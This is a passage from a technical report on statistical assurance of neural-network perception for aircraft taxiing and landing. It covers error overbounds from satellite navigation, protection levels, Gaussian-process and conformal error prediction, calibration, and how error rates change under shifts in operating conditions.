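More fundamentally, the method assumes that the errors just above the threshold belong to the same tail as the much larger ones. It would work fairly well for component B, because about 89 of 10,000 errors would exceed 1 metre and most of those would come from glare. But if glare affected only one image in 100,000, a test on 10,000 images would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the fitted tail would describe only the ordinary errors. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point that software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events, not because some measurable stress is too high.

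### Overbounds in satellite navigation

Engineers in satellite navigation usually bound the tail of the error distribution rather than estimate it exactly. They replace the distribution with an overbound, a simple distribution that gives large errors at least as much probability as the true one does.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. The error in its height, for example, is a weighted sum of the errors in those distances, with weights that depend on where the satellites are in the sky. Different aircraft may use different satellites, so aviation support systems broadcast a bound on each distance error, and each aircraft must combine these bounds into a bound on its own position error.

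Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, give the definition that DeCleene introduced in 2000. (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite systems.) If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, the overbound's function F_ob must satisfy

$$F_{ob}(x)\ge F(x)\ \text{ where } F(x)\le\tfrac12,\qquad F_{ob}(x)\le F(x)\ \text{ where } F(x)>\tfrac12$$

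The overbound has at least as much probability as the actual error distribution to the left of any point in the lower half, and to the right of any point in the upper half.

This is not enough to guarantee a bound on a sum of errors. Suppose a distance error is zero half of the time, −2 metres a quarter of the time and +2 metres a quarter of the time. A distribution that gives −2, −1, +1 and +2 metres a probability of a quarter each is an overbound for that error. The sum of two independent errors is more than 1.5 metres from zero 62.5 per cent of the time, but the sum of two independent draws from the overbound is that far from zero only 50 per cent of the time.

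DeCleene proved that this cannot happen if the errors are independent and the true error and the overbound both have distributions that are symmetric about zero with a single peak. Neither distribution in the example has a single peak.

Normal overbounds are popular because they are easy to combine. A weighted sum of independent normal errors is also normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. But a normal overbound can be very pessimistic when the true tail is heavy. For component B, the smallest normal overbound has a standard deviation of 4 metres, because any narrower one would eventually fall below B's tail. It implies that 62 per cent of errors exceed 2 metres, but only 0.62 per cent do.

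### The Cauchy-Gaussian overbound

Li and colleagues reduce this pessimism by using different curves for the centre and the tails. The Cauchy distribution has a sharp peak and very long tails:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\pi\lambda\,(1+x^2/\lambda^2)}$$

A heavy-tailed overbound can closely follow the centre of a heavy-tailed error distribution, but its tails are far too heavy. A normal (Gaussian) overbound is loose in the centre and tighter in the far tails.

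For symmetric errors with a single peak, the method first finds the narrowest Cauchy overbound and the narrowest normal one. At each point it uses whichever is closer to the true distribution. Where the two cumulative functions meet, the density jumps upwards, which breaks the single-peak condition. The method therefore joins them with a straight line tangent to both, so the density is constant between the points of contact.

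Real errors are often biased or asymmetric. For these, Li and colleagues use a pair of overbounds, one with a cumulative distribution function everywhere above the true one and the other everywhere below it. The overbounds for individual errors can be combined to bound their sum even if the error distributions are not symmetric or single-peaked, but the errors must still be independent.

The example error distribution is a mixture in which 90 per cent of errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre and 10 per cent have one of 10 metres. The normal overbound for this mixture has a standard deviation of 8.72 metres. In a simulated day of satellite positions with such errors, the new method gave a bound on the vertical position error that was on average 15 per cent lower than the one from the normal overbound.

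The simulation also shows how a bound can fail beyond the range used to fit it. The wide part of the mixture has a standard deviation of 10 metres, more than the overbound's 8.72, so errors beyond about 37 metres are more likely in the mixture than under the overbound. Only about one error in 50,000 is that large, but the bounds are meant for a risk of one in a billion.

Li and colleagues also tested the method on one hour of satellite data from a built-up part of Hong Kong, with 4,562 measurement errors. They kept only satellites between 30 and 35 degrees above the horizon, where reflections from buildings are common, and used these errors as the worst case for all satellites. The method's average bound on the vertical error was 21 per cent smaller than the bound from a stepped overbound published in 2012, and 48 per cent smaller than the bound from an established method with two normal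 curves. The largest vertical error, 2.89 metres, stayed within all three bounds.

These results show that the new bound is tighter, but the sample is far too small to confirm a risk of one in a billion. Even if all 4,562 errors were independent, the rule of three would only support a claim of about one in 1,500. The fitting procedure enforces the bound only over the range of observed errors, so beyond that range the claim depends on the assumption that the tail declines at least as fast as a normal curve.

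An earlier method used extreme-value theory to fit the tail of an overbound. Li and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that its bounds still hold when errors are added together, so its performance for position errors is unverified.

### Alert limits and protection levels

Aviation uses overbounds to decide whether a position estimate is safe to use at a given moment. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms used in this decision. The alert limit is the largest position error the operation can tolerate. The protection level is a bound on the current error, and the system calculates this bound as it runs. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning, and engineers set its maximum from an analysis of the possible accidents.

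If a taxiing aid had an alert limit of 2 metres and a protection level of 1.4 metres, the aircraft could use its estimate. If the protection level rose to 2.3 metres, the system would become unavailable, even if the actual error were only 10 centimetres. The protection level must therefore be large enough to be safe without making the system useless.

For a car on a freeway, Saleh and colleagues cite an accuracy requirement of 95 per cent of sideways errors within 0.24 metres, and an alert limit of 0.72 metres with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the errors were normally distributed and exactly 95 per cent fell within 0.24 metres, about four in a billion would exceed the alert limit. Component B's errors, scaled down to the same accuracy, would exceed it far more often, so meeting the accuracy requirement gives little assurance that errors will stay within the alert limit.

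A protection level must also cover faults the system fails to detect. Suppose a taxiing aid averages the estimates of two independent instruments, each with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Each instrument also has a fault of unknown size on one occasion in 10,000. The permitted integrity risk is 10⁻⁵, half for ordinary noise and half for faults, and the false alarm rate is 10⁻⁵.

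The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. To meet the false-alarm rate, the system raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 0.62 metres. The probability of a fault in one instrument or the other is 2 in 10,000, so the system can miss 2.5 per cent of faults and stay within its risk budget. It misses a fault of 0.90 metres 2.5 per cent of the time, and such a fault shifts the average by half its size, 0.45 metres. Smaller faults shift the average less, and larger ones are easier to detect. Adding 0.32 metres for noise to the 0.45-metre shift gives a protection level of 0.77 metres.

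If the same glare shifts both instruments' readings by 1 metre, the difference between them stays near zero. The system then raises no alarm, even though the 1 metre error exceeds the protection level.

### Protection levels for a landing camera

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, August 2026) applied this method to a landing aircraft. As in the landing system described earlier, a neural network locates the runway's four corners, but this one also reports an uncertainty for each. A conventional program then finds the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) by minimising the mismatch between the reported corners and where they should appear from that pose.

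Each of the four corners has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so there are eight measurements for six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The two extra measurements can be used to check whether the corners are consistent with one another. Satellite receivers perform the same kind of check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

In the fault model, ordinary errors are normally distributed with the standard deviation that the network outputs. A fault is any error outside this pattern, such as a misidentified corner or runway edge. Each corner independently has a 10⁻⁴ probability of a fault. The check can cover only one faulty corner out of four at a time, because it needs the other three to determine the six unknowns of the pose.

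For small changes in pose, the relation between the pose and the measurements is nearly linear. After dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, Bruvik and colleagues write

$$z=H\beta+v+f$$

Here z is the mismatch in the eight measurements, β is the error in the pose, v is the ordinary noise and f is the fault. The matrix H describes how each measurement changes with the pose. The least-squares solution absorbs any part of the noise or fault that looks like a change in pose. The rest remains as the residual,

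$$r=(I-HH^{\dagger})(v+f)$$

where H† is the matrix that turns measurements into the estimated pose. Without a fault, the squared length of r follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The system rejects the image if r is too long, at a threshold set by the permitted rate of false alarms.

A dangerous fault shifts the pose a lot and the residual only a little. For each corner, the method finds the fault direction with the largest ratio of pose error to residual, called the slope g. It then finds the residual size λ at which a fault would go undetected as often as the risk budget allows. The protection level for each part of the pose is

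$$PL=g_{\max}\,\lambda+k\,\sigma$$

where g_max is the largest slope for any corner, σ is the standard deviation of that part of the pose due to noise, and k is the margin for noise. With a false-alarm budget and an integrity-risk budget of 10⁻⁵ each, the threshold works out at about 4.8, λ at about 7 and k at about 4.6.

Bruvik and colleagues calculated protection levels for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long. They assumed independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one pixel and used no real images or neural network. At 2 kilometres from the runway, the protection level for the distance along the approach was over 700 metres. Over the distances studied, the sideways and vertical protection levels ranged from 24 metres, about half the runway's width, to 52 metres.

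If another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation exactly, the protection levels at 2 kilometres fell to less than 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically. Adding reference points along the runway edges also lowered the protection levels. At 1 kilometre, the along-approach level fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with 20. With many points, the noise term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the fault term to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of points. Both terms are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the protection level.

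### Do these methods carry over to neural networks?

The consistency check carries over well from satellites to neural networks. It treats the network as a black box and examines the actual image in flight, so it can detect a misplaced corner even if the cause never appeared in any test. The probabilities are harder to justify, because engineers can estimate satellite fault rates from years of monitoring, but Bruvik and colleagues had no comparable record for neural networks. They say that operational use would require a bound on the network's fault rate and a check of its reported uncertainties.

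If the network output a standard deviation of one pixel when the true value was two, the noise margin would be half as large as it should be, and ordinary noise would exceed it about 2 per cent of the time instead of about five times in a million. The network would also have to output suitable uncertainties for unusual images, where its errors may be largest.

Independence between the corners is a more serious assumption. Separate satellites have separate clocks, so a jump in one clock need not affect the others, but all four corners come from one network and one image. If each corner were faulty independently at a rate of 10⁻⁴, two or more would be faulty together on only about 6 images in 100 million. But a network that follows the wrong runway edge would probably misplace two corners at once. If this happened on one image in 10,000, its probability would be ten times the entire risk budget,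 and the protection level would not cover it. If the network located all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would be consistent with each other and the check would not detect the error.

Even if the faults are independent, their rate must be low. At a fault rate of about 0.13 per cent per corner, the chance of two simultaneous faults alone uses up the whole budget of 10⁻⁵, so four corners cannot give a valid protection level.

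Overbounds have a similar problem when errors depend on the content of the image. In the earlier fog example, about 0.5 per cent of all errors are above +1.5 metres, but in fog 4.8 per cent are. An overbound that allowed 1 per cent of errors above +1.5 metres would be safe at that limit for the pooled data but unsafe in fog. Li and colleagues could take low satellites as their worst case because a receiver can calculate how high each satellite is in the sky, but no single measurement shows how difficult an image is for a network. An engineer could make a separate overbound for each known condition, but each would need its own test data, and there would be no test data for conditions that nobody had thought of.

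Averaging estimates from successive images does not help much either, because their errors are not independent and DeCleene's result does not apply.

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 independent images without a fault in a given corner to support the landing system's assumed fault rate of 10⁻⁴ for that corner. To show directly that two or more corners fail together on fewer than one image in a million, which is a tenth of the risk budget, the tester needs about 3 million images without such a failure.

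## Can the error be predicted for each input?

An error distribution for a whole population of images gives component B the same 0.62 per cent chance of an error above 2 metres whether the next image shows a clean centreline or glare. A per-input error distribution predicts the error on one particular image. If such predictions are accurate, the aircraft can use the network's estimate on easy images and slow down or hand over to a person on hard ones.

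### A Gaussian process fitted to the errors

Asaadi and colleagues predict the taxiing network's error with a second model, a Gaussian process. The method has five steps.

1. Run an image through the network and record the output of its first fully connected layer. This is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the visual patterns the earlier layers detected.
2. Shorten the list with principal components analysis, which replaces the features with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation between images.
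3. Use a clustering method such as k-means, which groups images with similar features, to choose the images for fitting the model.
4. Calculate the network's error on each chosen image, and fit the Gaussian process to these errors.
5. For a new image, calculate the shortened features and read off a mean and a variance for the error.

Only step 4 needs the true position, so step 5 also works in operation.

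A Gaussian process treats the errors on any set of images as jointly normal. A covariance function determines how similar the errors on two images should be. Asaadi and colleagues chose the squared exponential, which for shortened features x and x′ is

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,\exp\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here σ_f is the standard deviation that the model assumes for the error before it has any data, and ℓ is the distance over which errors stay similar. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, gives the prediction for a new image:

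$$\mu_*=k_*^{\top}K^{-1}e\qquad\qquad \sigma_*^2=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^{\top}K^{-1}k_*$$

The column e holds the known errors, the matrix K holds the covariances between the fitted images, and the column k∗ holds the covariances between the new image and each fitted image. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the known errors. The predicted variance is the variance assumed at the start minus the part that the known errors explain.

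The last term of the covariance formula printed in the 2019 study appears to be missing the factor k∗ᵀ. Without it, a model fitted to 600 images would require subtracting a column of 600 numbers from a single variance, which is undefined.

Suppose the model was fitted to only one image, on which the network's error was 0.8 metres. Let σ_f be 0.5 metres and ℓ be 1. A new image at distance d has a correlation of ρ = e^(−d²/2) with the fitted one, so the predicted mean is 0.8ρ and the predicted variance is 0.25(1 − ρ²). The earlier formula F(L) − F(−L), with the predicted normal distribution as F and 1 metre as L, gives the probability that the error stays within 1 metre.

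| Distance from the fitted image | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Probability that the error is within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 m | 0 m | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 m | 0.24 m | 89% |
| 1 | 0.49 m | 0.40 m | 90% |
| 3 | 0.01 m | 0.50 m | 95% |

The 95 per cent in the last row is misleading because it comes from the starting assumption that errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. At a distance of 3, the known error has almost no influence. An image of thick fog could get the same figure without any evidence about fog, so an engineer has to look at the predicted variance as well as the probability.

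The variance is limited because, as *Regression* points out, it depends on where the fitted images lie and not on the errors observed there. Suppose the errors jump between −1 and +1 metre on one group of similar images and are all near zero on another. If the images are equally close together in both groups, a model with fixed σ_f and ℓ predicts the same standard deviation for both.

These formulas also assume that the features determine the error exactly. If two images had the same shortened features but different errors, K would have no inverse and the calculation would fail. The textbook's version for noisy data adds a constant to the diagonal of K, which treats such differences as random noise.

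### The 2019 experiment

Asaadi and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator, at an airport where the painted centrelines vary in quality. They trained the taxiing network on images of clear weather at noon, then ran it on 5,600 images of clear and overcast weather at noon. They fitted the Gaussian process to 600 of these and tested it on other images from the same conditions. The actual error was within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean 68 per cent of the time, and within two 91 per cent of the time. A normal distribution would give 68 and 95 per cent, so they considered the model reasonably accurate in these conditions.

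But 9 per cent of the errors were outside two predicted standard deviations, about twice the 4.6 per cent expected from a normal distribution. These are the errors that matter for safety, because the model failed to allow for them. The mismatch may be much larger further out. For example, an engineer could scale a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, to match the 68 per cent of errors within one standard deviation. It would also match the 91 per cent within two, but would put about 1 per cent beyond four, compared with 0.006 per cent for a normal distribution.

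Results on a new taxi run could be worse. The test images came from the same collection as the 600 used to fit the model, so some may have been near-copies of those.

In one sequence of about 1,200 images in clear weather, the model predicted the errors well from about the 350th image onwards. Before that, its predicted standard deviation was abnormally large, which correctly indicated that its predictions were poor. It was still too small for some images, whose errors were more than two standard deviations from the predicted mean. Asaadi and colleagues suggest that the 600 images used to fit the model included too few like these.

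Asaadi and colleagues also ran the model on images of fog at noon and of clear weather at 6 pm, conditions it had not been fitted to. The predicted standard deviations were noticeably larger than in familiar conditions. They propose using this as a warning during operation, so that the aircraft relies on neither the network nor the error model when the predicted standard deviation exceeds a threshold set in familiar conditions. They do not report how many errors in fog or evening light fell within the predicted range.

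### Calibration and sharpness

Comparing 68 and 91 per cent with the normal figures is a simple calibration test. An error predictor is calibrated if, for every probability ρ, a fraction ρ of the actual errors fall below its predicted ρ quantile. To test this, an engineer calculates Fᵢ(eᵢ), the predicted probability of an error no greater than the actual one, for each image in a set with known positions. If the predictor is calibrated, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A calibration curve plots the fraction of values below ρ against ρ, and is a diagonal line for a calibrated predictor.

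A calibrated prediction can still be useless. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day. If that chance matches the yearly average, the forecast is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a predictor that gave component B's overall distribution for every image would be perfectly calibrated but would never warn of glare. A good predictor must also be sharp, meaning its distributions are narrow.

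Some scores measure calibration and sharpness together. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) mainly uses the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1[x\ge e]\big)^2dx$$

where F is the predicted distribution function and the second term is a step from 0 to 1 at the actual error e. Lower is better. Another common score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the actual error.

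The negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence much more heavily than the CRPS does. Suppose the actual error is 2 metres and two predictors gave normal distributions with a mean of zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the other with 1 metre. The CRPS is 1.9 for the overconfident predictor and 1.5 for the other, whereas the negative log-likelihoods are about 49 and 2.9. An engineer who worries about rare large errors should therefore not rely on the CRPS alone.

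### Networks that output a variance

The negative log-likelihood can also train a network to output its own standard deviation σ alongside its estimate. For a normal distribution and an error e, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\ln\sigma+\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For an error of 1 metre, the loss is 1.31 if σ is 0.5 metres, 0.50 if σ is 1 metre and 0.82 if σ is 2 metres. The σ² that minimises the average loss over a group of similar images is the network's mean squared error on them, so training pushes the network to predict larger standard deviations for the kinds of image on which it makes larger errors.

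Valentin and colleagues trained a landing network in this way to locate a runway's four corners. On 1,261 validation images, its average error was 0.8 pixels and its typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel. The calibration curve was close to the diagonal but showed slight overconfidence. They suggest increasing every predicted standard deviation by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

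The effect of a 20 per cent shortfall grows in the tail. If the errors are normally distributed, an unadjusted 95 per cent interval contains only about 90 per cent of them, and errors beyond four predicted standard deviations are about 14 times as common as predicted.

Other parts of an aircraft may need the predicted variance to work properly. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), which adds error distributions to an existing network that locates points in images, describes a landing system that feeds camera measurements into a Kalman filter, a standard program that combines measurements and gives more weight to those with smaller stated variances. Suppose the camera's stated standard deviation is 0.2 metres and another sensor's is 0.4 metres. The filter gives the camera 80 per cent of the weight and calculates a standard deviation of 0.18 metres for the combined estimate.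 If glare has raised the camera's true standard deviation to 0.8 metres but the stated value is still 0.2 metres, the true standard deviation of the combined estimate is 0.64 metres. With the right weights, it would have been 0.36 metres.

The same study found that normal distributions were substantially better calibrated on landing images, and attributed this to the constrained geometry of a landing and the lack of hidden or ambiguous points. Even for landings, Valentin and colleagues warn that a network's predicted uncertainty is reliable only on images similar to those it handles well. On unfamiliar images, the network may predict a small standard deviation and still be badly wrong.

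### Ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Each network outputs an estimate and a variance. By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined prediction is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their estimates, so it grows as the estimates differ more.

The five invented training runs described earlier show where this works and where it fails. On the image with a worn centreline, the five estimates had a standard deviation of 0.57 metres, so the ensemble would identify the image as difficult. On the image with a low sun, the standard deviation was only 0.20 metres, although all five networks were wrong by about 1.2 metres. If each network also output a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the ensemble's standard deviation would be 0.64 metres for the worn centreline, where its average error is zero, but only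 0.36 metres for the low sun, where its average error is much larger.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any network's estimate without assuming a shape for the error distribution. The basic procedure is as follows.

1. Set aside n calibration images with known positions that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the network's absolute error on each and sort these errors.
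3. For a coverage of 1 − α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
4. For each new image, give the interval from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

For the ten errors listed earlier and a coverage of 90 per cent, 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to k = 10, so q is the largest absolute error, 1.3 metres. The guarantee requires the ten calibration errors and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 11 is equally likely. The new error then has at most a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest, so the interval contains the true position with a probability of at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. For 95 per cent coverage, k would be 11, which is more than the number of errors, so the interval would be infinite. A finite interval at that coverage requires at least 19 calibration images.

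The tolerance limit described earlier needed 59 images because its guarantee is stronger. It covers 95 per cent of errors for at least 95 per cent of the test sets a tester might draw, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets. A conformal interval calibrated on 19 images has a 13.5 per cent chance of covering less than 90 per cent of future errors.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so it need not hold for any particular input or subgroup, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. In the earlier fog example, the network has a 1-metre bias on the 10 per cent of images that show fog. A 95 per cent conformal interval calibrated on many images would extend about 1 metre either side of the estimate. It would contain the true position on 99.9 per cent of clear images but only 51 per cent of foggy ones. If the aircraft could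 recognise fog, the engineer could calibrate on foggy images separately and obtain a guarantee for foggy images as a group, though not for each one.

Conformal prediction can also correct the intervals from another predictor. For each calibration error, the engineer divides its distance from the predicted mean by the predicted standard deviation. The engineer then finds the k-th smallest ratio and multiplies each new predicted standard deviation by it to get the interval's width on each side of the mean. If the errors in the 2019 experiment followed the t distribution described above, a 95 per cent interval would need about 2.4 predicted standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96.

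Like a tolerance limit, the interval gives no information about the errors beyond it. A guarantee that misses occur on at most one image in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration images.

### Results under changed conditions

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to give intervals that contain 95 per cent of the true values. The first test used data drawn at random from the same population as the training data. The second used data skewed towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature. The third, more severe test used data from outside the training range, such as a power plant's hottest days, or from a new situation, such as an engine with an unfamiliar fault.

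The table gives the average percentage of true values inside the intervals for some of the methods. The third column gives the percentage for the worst subgroup under the mild shift.

| Method | Same population | Mild shift | Worst subgroup, mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Decision trees that output a variance | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
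| Basic conformal prediction | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Conformal correction of a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% of the values it gave an interval for |

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the new input. When too few resemble it, the interval becomes infinite, so the method in effect gives no usable prediction. Under the severe shift, this happened for 85 per cent of inputs on average. That could be the right response for a taxiing aid if a person or another sensor can take over, but the aid would be unavailable most of the time.

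The Gaussian process did fairly well under the severe shift mainly because its intervals became very wide, averaging 56 per cent of the full range of the predicted quantity. The intervals depended heavily on the choice of covariance function. On data from a ship's gas turbine, the squared exponential gave intervals twice as wide as the full range, so they contained every true value but were useless. When Lawal and colleagues used the training data to select the function, coverage on this dataset fell from 100 to 80 per cent. On a dataset of buildings' heating needs, the same procedure raised coverage from 8 to 48 per cent. Asaadi and colleagues used the squared exponential without comparing alternatives, and these results suggest that they could not have determined which function to use for fog from tests in familiar conditions.

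The deep ensemble usually gave wider intervals where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 under the severe shift. The intervals were still too narrow, so their stated probabilities would be wrong, but their widths could help an aircraft pick out the least reliable estimates.

One dataset came from an air-quality sensor beside an Italian road. The Gaussian process, trained on data from before December, covered only 69 to 74 per cent of hourly readings in each month from December to March. The four methods in this test had covered 93 to 97 per cent of held-out hours from before December, so the problem was not visible in the earlier data.

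Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage fell when the calibration data were not independent of the training data. Basic conformal prediction covered 96 per cent of values for new engines when they calibrated it on separate engines, but only 90 per cent when they used other readings from the training engines. In the worst subgroup, coverage fell from 90 to 78 per cent. A developer of a taxiing aid should likewise reserve whole taxi runs for calibration, not individual frames.

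None of the seven datasets consists of images, so these percentages may not apply to a camera-based network. Seven datasets are also too few to rank the methods, and Lawal and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in the overall quality of the methods' intervals.

### Evidence for the error predictor itself

An assurance case that relies on an error predictor also needs evidence for the predictor. The method of Asaadi and colleagues requires that the Gaussian process "is itself shown to be accurate". In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues added that an assurance measure's validity depends partly on the limits of the statistical technique and on the data behind it. If the evidence for the predictor comes from another model, that model needs evidence too, and so on.

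*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) adds such a layer to a car that parks itself. The method first estimates the uncertainty of the car's object detector with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output changes. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, then combines this uncertainty with conditions such as rain, lighting and speed to give a confidence score. Experts supply most of the initial probabilities, which simulation data can later refine. The study demonstrates the method in a driving simulator but does not compare the confidence scores with how often the detector was right, so the reliability of the scores depends on the experts' judgment.

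Valentin and colleagues instead check the landing network's output against known geometry, using the kind of consistency check described earlier for protection levels. In their example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and no aircraft position could match all four predicted corners. The check clearly separated such cases from ordinary ones. But it uses the network's predicted standard deviations, so those still need separate evidence.

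Overstating uncertainty is not always safer. Predicted standard deviations that are too large make a protection level more cautious but the consistency check less sensitive, because a misplaced corner looks like ordinary noise. Valentin and colleagues say that slight underconfidence is generally preferable for safety because it keeps the check sensitive, but this reason conflicts with their own account of how the check works.

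An engineer can stop the regress by testing the predictor directly. The claim that at most 10 per cent of errors are more than two predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean is about a proportion, so the engineer can count the exceptions and calculate a confidence bound without assuming that the errors are normal. If 450 of 5,000 independent images were exceptions, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the proportion would be about 9.7 per cent. Like a bound on the network's own errors, this bound requires the images to be independent and to come from the right population.

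A good predictor can make the system safer without reducing the amount of testing. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one image in 1,000 and the predictor flags 90 per cent of these errors. The aircraft then acts on a dangerous error on only one image in 10,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the predictor flags at least 90 per cent, the engineer needs 29 dangerous errors, all flagged, which would take about 29,000 test images to find. Testing the network and predictor together for a rate of one in 10,000 would take about as many images, since the rule of three requires 30,000 with no unflagged dangerous error.

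The network and its error predictor can also fail on the same image, because the Gaussian process uses the taxiing network's features. If glare produces features like those of a clean centreline in the wrong place, the network will give a wrong position and the Gaussian process may predict a small error with a small variance. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that very different images can have similar features, and that principal components analysis may discard features that strongly affect the error.

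## Do errors measured in tests carry over to real use?

The bounds described so far apply to the population that the test images came from. An aircraft in service may encounter a different mix of images, and its network's errors will then have a different distribution even if the network stays the same.

### The same network with more fog

Suppose that a proportion wₖ of images come from condition k, and that Fₖ is the distribution function of the error in that condition. Over all conditions, the distribution function is

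$$F(x)=\sum_k w_k F_k(x)$$

The proportions wₖ are the operational profile, so an error distribution belongs to a component and a profile together.

The network from the earlier fog example has a 1-metre bias in fog, no bias in clear weather, and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in both. Half of its errors in fog exceed 1 metre, compared with 0.086 per cent in clear weather. If 1 per cent of images show fog, the probability that an error exceeds 1 metre is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.00086 = 0.58 per cent. If 10 per cent show fog, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.00086 = 5.1 per cent.

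The exceedance probability rises almost ninefold, while the mean absolute error rises only from 0.25 to 0.32 metres. The network easily meets a claim that at least 95 per cent of its errors are within 1 metre with 1 per cent fog, but narrowly fails to meet it with 10 per cent fog.

The mix of tasks has a similar effect on language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) assesses OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one and 55.2 per cent on the other, according to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). A user who drew 90 per cent of questions from the easier set would get correct answers about 87 per cent of the time, and one who drew 10 per cent from it would get them about 59 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed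 more evenly across the two sets, so the mix mattered less. The mixes in the study were illustrative, and nobody had measured them in real use.

Engineers often have little data on the profile itself. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates it from a usage log with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes how much weight prior belief gets but not what that belief is. If mₖ of M logged uses fall in condition k and the prior has weight s, the expected share of that condition lies between

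$$\frac{m_k}{M+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

With 20 logged taxi runs, none of them in fog, and s = 2, the expected share of fog is between 0 and 9 per cent. The network's exceedance probability is then between 0.09 and 4.6 per cent, however precisely the tester has measured its errors in each kind of weather. Years of weather records from the airport would narrow that range far more than extra test images.

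### What can change between the tests and real use

| Change | Example | What reweighting the test errors does |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of tested conditions | Fog rises from 1 to 10 per cent of use | Corrects the estimate |
| New errors within a tested condition | The fog is thicker than in the tests | Leaves the estimate wrong |
| Condition never tested | Snow | Nothing, because there are no errors to reweight |

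*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that separates a new mix from new errors. Let wₖ be the share of test images in condition k and pₖ the exceedance probability there, and let wₖ′ and pₖ′ be the corresponding values in use. For exceedance probabilities, the formula becomes

$$\sum_k w'_k\,p'_k-\sum_k w_k\,p_k=\underbrace{\sum_k (w'_k-w_k)\,p_k}_{\text{new mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w'_k\,(p'_k-p_k)}_{\text{new errors}}$$

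Suppose that fog rises to 10 per cent of use and is also thicker, so that 70 per cent of errors in fog exceed 1 metre instead of 50 per cent. The more frequent fog adds 4.5 percentage points to the probability that an error exceeds 1 metre, and the thicker fog adds another 2 points (0.1 × 0.2). The true probability is 7.1 per cent, but a tester who only reweights the old errors gets 5.1 per cent.

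Which of the two terms a change falls under depends on how the engineer defines the conditions. If the only conditions are "fog" and "clear", thicker fog counts as new errors. If the conditions also include visibility, thicker fog counts as a new mix, which reweighting can correct if the tests included some thick fog. If every image is its own condition, the network's estimate is fixed within each condition, so its error can change only if the same image now goes with a different true position. This could happen if a mechanic refitted the camera at a slightly different angle.

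In machine learning, covariate shift means that only the distribution of the inputs changes. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) criticises methods that assume everything else stays fixed, and proposes using the size of the observed change in inputs to predict the unobserved change in outcomes. A safety claim based on this method would need evidence that the first change predicts the second at the airport in question.

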